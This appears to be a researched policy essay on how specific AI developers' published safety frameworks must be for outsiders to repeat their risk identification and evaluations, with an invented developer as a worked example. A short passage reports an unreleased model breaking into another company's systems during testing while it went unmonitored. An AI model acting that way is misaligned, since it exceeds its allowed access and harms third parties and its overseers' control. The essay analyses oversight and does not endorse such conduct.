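# How specific published AI safety frameworks must be for outsiders to implement them independently

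## What is an AI safety framework, and what would it mean for an outsider to implement one?

An AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will keep catastrophic risks from its most capable models at an acceptable level. These risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and people losing control of an AI system. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) set the threshold for "catastrophic" at 10,000 deaths or 100 billion dollars of economic damage, though they acknowledge that it is somewhat arbitrary. Companies give the document different names. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

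Companies wrote those early frameworks on their own initiative. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had voluntarily promised to publish one by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits signatories to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless they reduce it, to explain how they chose those thresholds, and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy the model at all. The definitions at the end include the requirement that "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The text doesn't specify who should be able to assess this, so a developer could meet the requirement even if the assessment depended on laboratory notes that nobody outside the company could see.

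Twelve companies had published a framework by May 2025 (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*). The documents vary, but according to Alaga and colleagues, a typical one has four parts. The developer decides which harms to track and how they might come about (risk identification), gathers evidence about what a model can do (risk assessment), matches protective measures to the result (risk mitigation), and assigns people to make sure all of this happens (risk governance). There is no universal standard for acceptable risk, so each developer sets its own.

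### An invented example

Suppose a developer called Tarnwell has trained a new model and wants to sell access to it. (Tarnwell and all its numbers are made up.) Its staff consider who could do serious damage with the model and decide their one worry is criminals shutting down a town's water supply. They write a threat model, which describes who would cause the harm, the steps they would take, and what the AI would contribute. The attackers are a small gang with basic computer skills who can already buy malicious software and know how to demand a ransom. They do not know how to get from a water company's office network into the machines that run the pumps, but the AI might show them.

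Tarnwell then sets a threshold, the level of capability at which it has to respond. The threshold is reached if the model can get such a gang into the pump controls of a typical small water company. Nobody can try that on real towns, so Tarnwell builds an evaluation, a test that stands in for a real attack. Engineers set up 20 practice networks, give the model ordinary hacking tools, and allow it ten attempts at each network. Under Tarnwell's pass-fail criterion, it treats the threshold as reached if the model gets into 10 or more of the 20 networks.

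The model gets into 11, so Tarnwell needs safeguards. It restricts hacking-related uses to customers whose identity it has checked, monitors for signs of an attack, and protects the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy, more tightly. A named executive approves the release once those measures work.

Now suppose that the published framework contains only a promise to test whether Tarnwell's models give meaningful help to low-skilled attackers on critical infrastructure, and to apply appropriate safeguards if they do. Tarnwell has kept that promise, but outside teams trying to carry out the same process from that sentence could get very different results. Say the model has an 8 per cent chance of getting into a network on each attempt, regardless of earlier attempts. A team that allows one attempt per network should expect one or two successes out of 20, while a team that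 allows ten should expect about 11. Both teams have done what the sentence describes, but their expected results fall on opposite sides of a threshold of 10, which they would also have had to guess.

### The transparency criterion

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung wrote their rubric at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, so that governments, academics and civil society could grade these documents. It has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators that specify what the criteria cover. The transparency criterion addresses the Tarnwell problem. If a developer is imprecise or leaves out crucial information, two people can interpret the same commitments differently.

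The criterion has three indicators, which are clarity, comprehensiveness and rationales. For clarity, developers should avoid jargon and ambiguous terms, use terms consistently, and be as brief as possible. For comprehensiveness, they should not leave out details such as the risk identification process and the pass-fail criteria for evaluations. Alaga and colleagues want descriptions "comprehensive enough for third parties to implement the safety framework independently", and compare this to science, where authors must describe their methods in enough detail for others to replicate a study. Rationales are the reasons behind the design, such as why the company thinks a given set of safeguards is adequate for a given level of capability.

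A developer can satisfy one indicator and fail another. If Tarnwell published "10 of 20 networks, ten attempts each", that would be clear, but readers would not know why the number is 10 rather than 5. Clarity also conflicts with comprehensiveness, since a document that is as short as possible is unlikely to have room for a full test procedure. Linked technical annexes could solve this, and for rationales the rubric explicitly allows a link in place of an explanation in the main text.

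A fully transparent framework can still be a bad one, though its transparency gives readers a chance to find that out. Alaga and colleagues grade credibility, the likelihood that the framework would actually keep risks acceptable, as a separate criterion. In their table of made-up sample grades, one framework gets an A for transparency and a D for credibility.

The industry's own guidance is less demanding. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, recommends that companies define clear thresholds, give a rationale for them and describe how they plan to approach evaluation. The components it lists do not include whether an outsider could carry out the process. The GovAI rubric has no sample commitments, a limitation the paper acknowledges, so a developer who wanted an A for comprehensiveness would have to work out alone how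 much detail is enough.

### Three kinds of reproducibility

The comparison with replication could help settle how specific a framework must be, but scientists do not agree on what "replication" means. Some disciplines use "reproducible" for what others call "replicable", and vice versa. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) traced this confusion across many fields. Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis's *What does research reproducibility mean?* (2016) reviewed the competing definitions and proposed three more exact terms. A 2017 Scientifically Sound blog post of the same name summarises them.

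*Methods reproducibility* means giving enough detail about procedures and data for someone else to repeat the procedure exactly. Tarnwell would achieve it by publishing the design of its 20 networks, the list of tools, the ten attempts, and what counts as getting in.

*Results reproducibility* means that an independent study, matched as closely as possible to the original, produces the same results. Good documentation helps but cannot guarantee this, because results also vary by chance. If Tarnwell's 20 networks are equally hard, about one in five exact repeats, with the same model and procedure, would score 9 or lower, which is below the line. A framework that another team could apply reliably would therefore need a rule for scores close to the line, such as a second round of tests or a safety margin.

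*Inferential reproducibility* means that people draw similar conclusions from repeating a study or reanalyzing the original data. It can fail even when everyone accepts the numbers. Given a score of 11 out of 20, one team might argue that it overstates the danger because the practice networks had no human defenders, while another might argue that it understates the danger because a real gang would try a hundred times.

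Taken literally, the comparison in the rubric covers only methods reproducibility, since it concerns how fully authors describe their methods. But Alaga and colleagues also list pass-fail criteria among the things a developer must not omit, and these criteria determine what to conclude from a result. If two teams repeat every test and then disagree about whether the model is too dangerous to release without safeguards, they have not implemented the same framework in any useful sense. So the standard has to include some inferential reproducibility, which is probably the hardest part to meet.

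### Four purposes

How much detail an outsider needs also depends on their purpose. Four purposes are worth separating, and each generally requires more detail than the one before.

| Purpose | What the outsider does | What Tarnwell would have to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Criticise the framework | Judges whether the plan looks sound | The threat model, the threshold, the type of test, and reasons for each |
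| Check compliance | Finds out whether Tarnwell kept its promises | Commitments definite enough to break, with dates and responsible people |
| Repeat the assessment | Runs the same tests on the same model and derives a verdict | The networks or instructions for building them, tools, number of attempts, scoring rules, treatment of close scores |
| Apply the framework to another model | Runs the whole process on a model Tarnwell never tested | All of the above, plus rules for choosing new threats and for replacing tests that have become too easy |

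Readers can criticize a framework in some depth even when it gives little detail, because they can see what it leaves out without running any tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with publishing or updating fuller frameworks, but says that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

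To be checked for compliance, a framework must contain commitments that a company could break. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, in which an outside party checks whether a company followed its own framework, from adequacy reviews of whether the framework is any good. They warn that a compliance review can become a box-ticking exercise when commitments are vague enough to permit a wide range of behaviour. One of their examples is a line in Anthropic's 2025 policy that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, which a company could follow without ever consulting an expert. They would replace such clauses with conditions that trigger a consultation.

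Still, a compliance reviewer can ask the company questions, which an independent implementer by definition cannot do. Depending on the arrangement, the reviewer may read internal reports and interview staff, and can use what they learn to turn a loose commitment into a checkable one. A company could thus pass a rigorous compliance review even if no outsider could implement its framework from the public document.

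Someone who wants to repeat the developer's assessment needs to know the test conditions. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation, or enough to judge whether its conclusions generalise.

Applying a framework to a different model requires even more information, because a procedure written for one model is full of choices that suited that model. A much stronger model might get into all 20 of Tarnwell's networks on the first attempt, which would make the test too easy to measure its ability. The outsider would then have to build harder networks, so the instructions need to explain what made the old ones a fair stand-in for a water company. Homewood and colleagues cite Meta and OpenAI as companies that define acceptable risk relative to what competitors have already deployed. Anyone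 who applied such a rule to another model a year later would need to know what was on the market by then, and might properly reach a different decision from the same test score.

The rubric leaves it unclear whether "implement" means repeating the assessment or applying the framework afresh. The comparison with replication suggests the first. The ordinary meaning of the word suggests the second, since a developer applies its framework each time it trains a new model. There is also a practical argument for this more demanding reading, because the developer's own staff will have to apply the framework to future models too. If the text doesn't explain how, only the people who wrote it will know the actual procedure, and that knowledge may be lost when they leave.

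### How well does science meet the standard?

Scientific papers, too, can lack the detail outsiders need to repeat the work. From 2013 to 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat key experiments from influential laboratory papers on cancer, published between 2010 and 2012, mostly in the Nature and Cell families of journals. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team selected 193 experiments from 53 papers and tried to write a complete protocol for each from the published text. It could not do so for any of them without asking the original researchers questions.

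The gaps differed greatly in size. The team graded how much clarification each experiment needed, and found that 17 (9 per cent) needed only a little, 77 needed some, 60 a moderate amount, 29 a strong amount, and 10 an extreme amount. For one experiment that needed only a little, the paper omitted catalogue numbers for materials, the density of the cells at one stage, and some settings for a measuring instrument. For one that needed an extreme amount, the paper omitted how many cells the researchers had injected into the mice and on which days they took the measurements.

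When asked for help, the authors were very or extremely helpful for 41 per cent of the experiments. For 32 per cent, they were no help at all or did not reply. In one case, the authors were asked for details of a protocol and replied that they had used a standard procedure.

A full protocol was not enough either. The team sent its protocols to peer reviewers, often including the original authors, before starting any laboratory work. Of the 76 experiments it then started, 51 needed changes during the work, sometimes because tumours did not grow or cells did not take up a gene as expected. The team completed 50 of the 76. It also had to decide what would count as success. Scientists have no single accepted method for that, so the project used seven, as its companion paper *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* explains.

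These findings may not fully apply to AI evaluations. The team chose influential papers from one field, in which much depends on living cells and animals that behave differently from one laboratory to the next. A developer can share an automated test of an AI model as code, including every setting, but a researcher can't specify a living animal that completely. Some AI evaluations should therefore be easier to document than a cancer experiment.

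But none of the 193 experiments in prominent papers met the standard of "repeatable without asking", so a framework's failure to meet it is, on its own, poor evidence that the developer is hiding something. A yes-or-no standard that everything fails also doesn't help a grader compare frameworks. The grades that Errington and colleagues used are more informative. A grader could try to write out a framework's full procedure and count the questions that only the developer could answer. A framework that leaves five questions about tool settings is much closer to being implementable than one that leaves open which threats to test for, although an outsider could not implement either unaided.

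### Where the comparison fails

The cancer researchers also needed materials. For 136 of the 193 experiments, they requested cell lines, antibodies or other key supplies that they could not buy, and the original authors were willing to share them for 94. When the paperwork for one piece of DNA dragged on for more than a year, the team made the DNA itself. An outsider who wants to repeat an evaluation of a leading AI model needs the model, and cannot make another one. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) reports that external evaluators often receive limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. It distinguishes access levels that run from sending questions and reading answers ("black-box") up to inspecting the model's internals ("white-box"). A team that has only the public product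 cannot run a test that requires white-box access, even if the test is perfectly described.

Some details are also dangerous to publish. If Tarnwell released its 20 practice networks with working solutions, it would help train real attackers. It might also spoil the test, since a later model trained on the solutions would score high by reproducing them. The Seoul signatories promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, and they undertook to share more with trusted parties such as their home governments. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, and propose auditors with deep access in place of full publication. But a signatory could use the same exception to withhold a procedure that is merely embarrassing, and a reader of the public text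 could not tell why it was withheld.

Developers keep revising their frameworks, whereas a published paper stays fixed. The index in *Published company policies*, maintained by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists Anthropic's policy from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4, with four versions dated between February and May 2026 alone. Alaga and colleagues count regular revision as a strength, which seems reasonable in a field that moves this fast. But outsiders need a version number to know which procedure "Anthropic's framework" refers to, and a team that spends six months carefully repeating that procedure may reach a verdict under rules the company has since replaced.

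The deepest difference is that an experiment ends with a finding, while a framework also leads to a decision to release a model, restrict it or hold it back. A second laboratory that gets a different experimental result can publish it, but an outside team that establishes that Tarnwell's model gets into 11 networks has no power to withhold the model. The team might also accept every measurement and still think the release wrong, because it would tolerate less risk to a town's water than Tarnwell does. It can hope to reproduce the reasoning behind the decision, but only if Tarnwell has published how much risk it accepts, who decides, and what that person may take into account. If the executive can approve the release anyway, for reasons the framework doesn't specify, an outsider could carry out every test correctly and still not know what Tarnwell will do. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier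 Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the frameworks of twelve developers, found this problem in real frameworks, whose commitments were vague enough to make the companies' decisions difficult to predict.

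## What would an outsider need in order to repeat the risk identification?

Everything later in a framework depends on which harms the staff chose to worry about. Tarnwell, the invented developer, would not have built its 20 practice networks if its staff had not thought of the water supply. To identify the same risks independently, an outsider would need to know where the staff looked for candidate risks, what rule they used to keep or drop each one, and how they think each remaining harm could come about. The outsider would also need their scales for severity and likelihood, their method of searching for risks nobody has listed yet, and some account of which experts they asked and what they did when the experts disagreed.

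OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good test case because it includes explicit criteria for which risks to track. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) still applies the framework's thresholds and puts the Astra model at the highest one for cybersecurity.

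### Where candidate risks come from

OpenAI describes its risk identification in one sentence, as a "holistic risk assessment process" that draws on the company's internal research and "signals" and, where appropriate, on feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government, as well as on legal and policy mandates. An outsider can read academic papers and consult experts, but has no access to the internal research and cannot know which papers or experts mattered. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is no more specific. Its one paragraph on risk identification mentions internal risk taxonomies, internal expertise and relevant external research.

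The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* offers more of a method. The report describes how member companies, including OpenAI and Google, choose and analyse extreme risks. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crash, and ask how AI might help cause it, or start from what models can do and ask what harm might follow. The Forum recommends combining the two and lists tools for deeper analysis: forecasting studies, expert surveys, workshops, historical comparisons, and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

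An outsider could start work with that. To follow one company's search, though, they would also need the catastrophes and capabilities the company started from, and a list of every candidate risk it considered. The rejected candidates matter most, because a reader who sees only the final list can't tell a risk that the staff examined and dropped from one they never considered.

### Would two teams both drop persuasion?

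OpenAI's rule for tracking a capability is that the risk it creates must meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path by which frontier AI enables severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model leads to severe harm, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
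- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome as described (at that scale, by that actor, or for that cost) with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The Frontier Model Forum gives four features that overlap heavily with OpenAI's criteria, but measurability isn't one of them. This could matter a good deal, since OpenAI's rule can exclude a risk simply because nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI has a second list, its Research Categories, for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. In 2025, OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons there. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so a reader can guess that measurability was the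 problem.

Persuasion is a harder case. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked it as one of four risks, with its own scale. A model at the "high" level would be as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A "critical" model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and OpenAI said this would make it a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

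The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which criterion they failed. It added that many of the challenges need solutions at a systemic or societal level, which is not one of the five criteria. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), assigned persuasion to other policies, such as limits on political campaigning with OpenAI's products and investigations of influence operations.

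Two careful teams applying the five criteria to persuasion would probably agree that the risk is plausible, because OpenAI had already described how the harm might happen. They might well disagree about whether it meets the other four criteria.

To test persuasion, Google DeepMind (2026) measured participants' attitudes, randomly assigned them to one of two AI conditions or to a comparison without AI, then measured their attitudes again and looked at their behaviour. One team could accept this as measurement, while the other could object that a change of opinion in a study does not closely track the potential for thousands of deaths.

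The severity criteria include no rule for how far along the causal chain to count harm. If an AI-driven campaign swung a national election, a team that counts only direct harm would record no deaths, while a team that also counts a war started by the new government might easily record thousands.

Whether a risk counts as "net new" depends on how a team words the outcome. "A foreign power swings an election" was arguably possible in 2021, but "five people swing an election for $10,000" probably wasn't. Persuasion is usually slow and other people can argue back, but an election result can stand for years.

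These criteria could justify dropping persuasion, most easily on grounds of severity or speed, but they could also justify keeping it, so they don't determine the list. They also can't explain why persuasion is missing from the Research Categories. It would belong off that list only if it had no potential even to contribute to severe harm, which is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI wrote in 2023. OpenAI may have thought its other policies were enough, but then it was applying a sixth rule that an outsider would need to know.

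Developers have disagreed about whether to include persuasion. Five months after OpenAI dropped it, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, described the concern as models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google agrees that this kind of harm is slower and that society can defend itself, but treats those facts as reasons against very costly security measures. Under OpenAI's rule, the same facts could remove the risk from the list altogether. Google's framework has no inclusion criteria comparable to OpenAI's, so an outsider using it would have even less guidance on whether to include the next candidate risk.

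Two OpenAI documents also list different risks. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It describes the search for risks in almost the same words as the 2025 framework, but its list includes harmful manipulation, which the earlier one leaves out. Its severity bar is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, and its legal purpose may also have affected the list. An outsider who had only the shared description of the process could not have worked out which of the two lists it would produce.

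### One threat model at two levels of detail

Once a risk is on the list, someone has to describe how it would happen. The Frontier Model Forum calls this step, threat modelling, a "structured, repeatable process", and its later report explains that a threat model should describe how an adversary would use the AI, for which tasks, and with which model capabilities and other tools.

Suppose Tarnwell adds a second risk to its list, "AI-assisted cyberattacks on power companies", and publishes only those words. An outsider choosing an evaluation would probably pick an existing hacking test, such as puzzles from hacking competitions or a collection of programs with known flaws. That would be sensible, since a model that does well on such tests is presumably more dangerous than one that does badly. But the outsider couldn't tell from the category whether the skills these tests measure are the ones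 attackers lack to cause a blackout.

The table fills in the threat model. Every entry, including the numbers, is invented.

| Part | Tarnwell's entry | What it tells the test designer |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Six activists with ordinary computer-security skills and no engineers among them | Recruit people with that background |
| Steps | Enter the office network, reach the control systems, cut the power, delay the repair | Find the step where the group gets stuck and test that |
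| Bottleneck | They can cut the power, but don't understand the equipment well enough to keep it off for more than a few hours | Measure how long the outage lasts, since getting in is not the hard part |
| AI contribution | Explains the equipment, in place of a specialist they could not hire | Compare people who have the model with people who don't |
| Harm estimate | One million people lose power for three days, with 60 deaths and $600 million of losses | Count an outage as serious if it lasts three days |

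With this information, the outsider would set up a simulated control room, give half the participants the model and the other half only ordinary reference material, and compare how long the simulated outages last. This experiment is very different from a set of hacking puzzles, and the two could produce opposite results, because a model might solve every puzzle and know almost nothing about power equipment.

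Changing a single entry changes the test again. If the group already had an engineer but only enough people to attack one company at a time, the AI would contribute labour, and the outsider should test whether the model can run many attacks unattended. That test is close to OpenAI's "High" cybersecurity threshold, which a model reaches if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. OpenAI's two examples are automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets and automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. An outsider would naturally test for those two, and could miss a model whose main danger was that it taught activists about power equipment.

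Google's cyber threshold is closer to the one-line version: "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". ("Uplift" is the extra help an attacker gets from the model.) Google says it has developed specific scenarios for each risk area, but the framework doesn't include them. Some of this material appears elsewhere, such as in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), a report on a single model with a section on threat modelling for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An outsider would therefore have to read the model reports alongside the framework, and might still lack details that a developer considers too dangerous to publish.

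### How bad, how likely, and according to whom

Tarnwell's $600 million estimate assumes that one million people lose $200 a day for three days. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, that loss and 60 deaths are both far too small to count as severe, so the power company would not qualify for tracking on this scenario alone. Under OpenAI's 2026 governance framework, 60 deaths are enough. The Frontier Model Forum gives "tens of billions of dollars" as an indication of large-scale economic damage, but acknowledges that developers have no standard figure. An outsider needs the developer's threshold and the arithmetic behind each estimate, because a different assumption about daily losses could change whether a scenario meets the threshold.

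The criteria for likelihood are even vaguer. OpenAI's plausibility criterion requires only a causal path, with no minimum probability. According to the Forum's report, an unlikely risk can be credible if it is severe enough, and estimates in this field are mostly qualitative. When developers do use numbers, these often come from experts because there is little historical data.

Google's phrase "additional expected harm" implies multiplying the probability of an event by the damage it would do, then taking the difference the model makes. If one team estimated that Tarnwell's model would raise the yearly chance of the three-day blackout from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, it would get an additional expected harm of 0.04 × 60, or 2.4 deaths a year. A team that estimated a rise to only 2 per cent would get 0.6. Neither team could tell from the threshold alone whether its result was "severe".

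People would have to estimate those probabilities. Suppose Tarnwell asks five experts how likely the blackout would be in a given year if attackers had the model, and they answer 1, 2, 2, 5 and 40 per cent. The median is 2 per cent and the mean is 10. If Tarnwell tracks anything above 5 per cent, whether it tracks the blackout depends on which average it uses. It might be wiser to ask the expert who answered 40 what the others had overlooked, but an outsider would have to know that Tarnwell did this. The published record should therefore include the questions, the experts' fields, the spread of their answers and the rule for combining them.

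OpenAI is fairly clear about who makes the final decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models, and its chair makes any final decisions the group needs. Company leadership appoints the chair and members and can act without them, and the board can reverse a decision. But OpenAI does not explain how the group should weigh one expert's opinion against another's, so an outsider could copy the structure, appoint equally qualified people, and end up with a different list of risks.

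### Searching for risks nobody has listed

OpenAI's 2023 framework had a named process for finding "unknown unknowns". OpenAI admitted that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to assess continually whether it needed new categories, by following research and monitoring how people misused its models. The 2025 version has no process under that name. Under it, OpenAI will update the list of tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant, and will review research on the categories it has already named. Google commits to keep assessing whether there are other risk areas. The Frontier Model Forum suggests studying how people use released models, consulting experts from fields outside the current list, and checking anything they find against its four features.

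A developer could publish how often it runs this kind of search, who takes part, what they read, what questions they start from and when they stop. Another team could follow every instruction and still think of different risks, because the instructions organise the thinking but don't supply the ideas. This is the main reason that risk identification is harder to write down as a procedure than testing. Two teams that get different scores on the same test can compare settings and look for the cause, but they may find no setting that explains why only one of them thought of a particular risk.

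There is also no complete list of risks to compare against, so a reader can check whether each item on a list belongs there, but not whether any are missing. Tarnwell could partly check for missing risks by adapting a method from ecologists, who estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Two teams would list risks without talking to each other. Suppose one team lists 20 risks, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's risks, so if its 15 risks are also about half of all risks, there are about 30. The two lists cover 25 of them, which leaves about five that neither team found. The method assumes that the teams search independently. People who have read the same reports tend to think of the same risks, which makes the lists overlap too much and the estimate of missing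 risks too low.

An unexpected harm can also fall within a category that is already on the list. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Cybersecurity had been on OpenAI's list since 2023, and the 2025 framework mentions models that get past the sandbox meant to contain them. But the harm it describes there is that OpenAI could lose its ability to track other risks, not that a model could break into another company during a test. A search for missing risks therefore has to cover the ways that known kinds of harm might happen, as well as new kinds of harm.

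One reply is that outsiders don't need to regenerate the list as long as they can criticize it, which is usually easier. An engineer at a power company might never have come up with Tarnwell's threat model, but could see at once that the activists would get stuck at a different step, or that crews would restore the power within a day. The rationales that the GovAI rubric calls for make such criticism possible.

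OpenAI's 2025 changes drew criticism of this sort. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided, with some praising the clearer risk categories. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risk areas and warned that OpenAI's change log was incomplete. Critics could compare the two versions because OpenAI had published both, and the second included criteria. On persuasion, however, they had to guess which criterion to argue about. If OpenAI had added one sentence naming the criterion and the reason, they would have had a claim to test against evidence.

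The reply works well for risks that Tarnwell has written down, including those it rejected. It works less well for risks that nobody at the company has imagined, since a reader has to think of them unprompted and then persuade the company to respond. This matters most to an outsider who applies the framework to a new, stronger model, because that model could cause harms that Tarnwell had no reason to consider.

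## What would an outsider need in order to repeat the evaluations?

An outsider can work out from a good threat model what kind of test to run, but not how the developer ran it. Developers mostly leave test procedures out of their frameworks, because the tests change with almost every model, and publish them instead in system cards, the reports that accompany each model.

To give a full procedure for its water-company test, Tarnwell would have to write down the following (the details are again invented).

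| Detail | Tarnwell's entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Snapshot of 3 March, the same as the released model except that it doesn't refuse |
| Fine-tuning | One short round of extra training, on 5,000 examples, to stop the refusals |
| Tasks | 20 practice networks, which staff picked at random from 60 designs |
| Prompt | The full text, including what the model learns about its target |
| Tools and agent software | A Linux computer with a named list of hacking tools, and the program that passes the model's commands to it |
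| Budget | Two million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) or six hours per attempt |
| Attempts | Ten per network; one success is enough |
| Grading | A script checks whether a dummy pump has stopped; two engineers check 40 attempts by hand and agree with the script on 39 |
| Human baseline | Eight professional security testers with two days each; the median tester gets into seven networks |
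| Exclusions | If a network crashes, staff rerun the attempt once, then count it as a failure |
| Statistics | The result of every attempt on every network, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the total |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first model that the company treated as having reached its "High" cybersecurity threshold. It made that decision after GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, passed all of OpenAI's three hacking tests, but acknowledged that it could not be certain the model really had the capability.

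### Which version of the model, and does it refuse?

A developer may use one product name for several versions of a model, including early snapshots, the released model, and copies trained to stop refusing dangerous requests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to specify which versions they tested, whether any of them was the released one, and which safeguards were active. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether a low score means that Tarnwell's model lacks the information needed to reach the pumps, or that it has the information and refuses to give it. The difference matters because a criminal who found a way around the refusals could get the information only if the model had it.

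Refusals also complicate the scoring. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave a deliberately safe answer to 30 per cent of the questions, while GPT-5.2-Codex did so for only 0.1 per cent. OpenAI gives this as the reason why GPT-5.2-Thinking seems to dip on the chart. It adds, in one sentence, that it counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. A model that answered 55 per cent of the questions correctly and refused another 30 per cent would therefore score 55 per cent on the chart but 85 per cent in the threshold decision. An outsider who repeated the test without knowing this rule could reach a different conclusion about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

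Training a model not to refuse can also change its abilities. McCaslin and colleagues point to an earlier OpenAI model that did better on two tests with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the training that removed them had damaged its abilities. This is one reason to ask what data was used in any fine-tuning. "We fine-tuned the model" could mean a light retraining to stop refusals or weeks of practice on hacking problems, which might enable the model to pass tests it would otherwise fail.

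### Which tasks, and which ones dropped out?

One of OpenAI's three hacking tests was CVE-Bench, a public set of 40 challenges based on real flaws in web applications. OpenAI ran only 34 of them because it had trouble moving the test to its own systems. It also withheld the applications' source code from the model and gave it a general description of the task instead of describing the flaw. An outsider can withhold the same information, but would also need to know which six challenges OpenAI left out.

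GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent on the 34 challenges. Depending on how it did on the six that OpenAI left out, its score on the full set could have been anywhere from about 76 to about 92 per cent. Its predecessor, which OpenAI had judged not consistent enough for "High", scored 87 per cent. That three-point gap amounts to about one challenge out of 34, so the six missing challenges could easily make a bigger difference.

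Published selection rules can still leave room for judgement. In OpenAI's capture-the-flag test, a model has to break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI took the challenges from public sources, and an in-house expert decided which ones needed professional skill. Another expert could follow the same rules and pick an easier set.

An outsider would also need to know how to score attempts that crash or return nothing. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), which compares small and large models at extracting facts from text, counts them as errors. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks models by how repetitive their writing is, leaves them out of the average. Only about 1 per cent of the outputs in *SlopBench* were missing, but they were concentrated, with one model lacking 77 of its 270 answers in a single category. When the researchers rescored all 18 models on only the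 scenarios that every model had completed, seven models in the middle of the ranking changed places.

Tarnwell's verdict could depend on whether it counts networks that crash. Its threshold is 50 per cent. If three of its 20 networks crash and the model gets into nine of the other 17, the success rate is 45 per cent if all 20 count, which is below the threshold, and 53 per cent if only the working networks count, which is above it.

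### Prompts, tools and software

Small changes in a test's question format can hide a real difference between models. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compare this with the version the test's makers recommend, in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, when it may have reached the ceiling of the easier test.

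*There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) examines the same problem in the public leaderboards that rank language models. A harness is the software that puts questions to a model and scores its answers. The researchers scored the same questions under 26 configurations, which varied, for example, the order of the answer options. They conclude that the rankings depend heavily on questions that a model gets right under some configurations and wrong under others.

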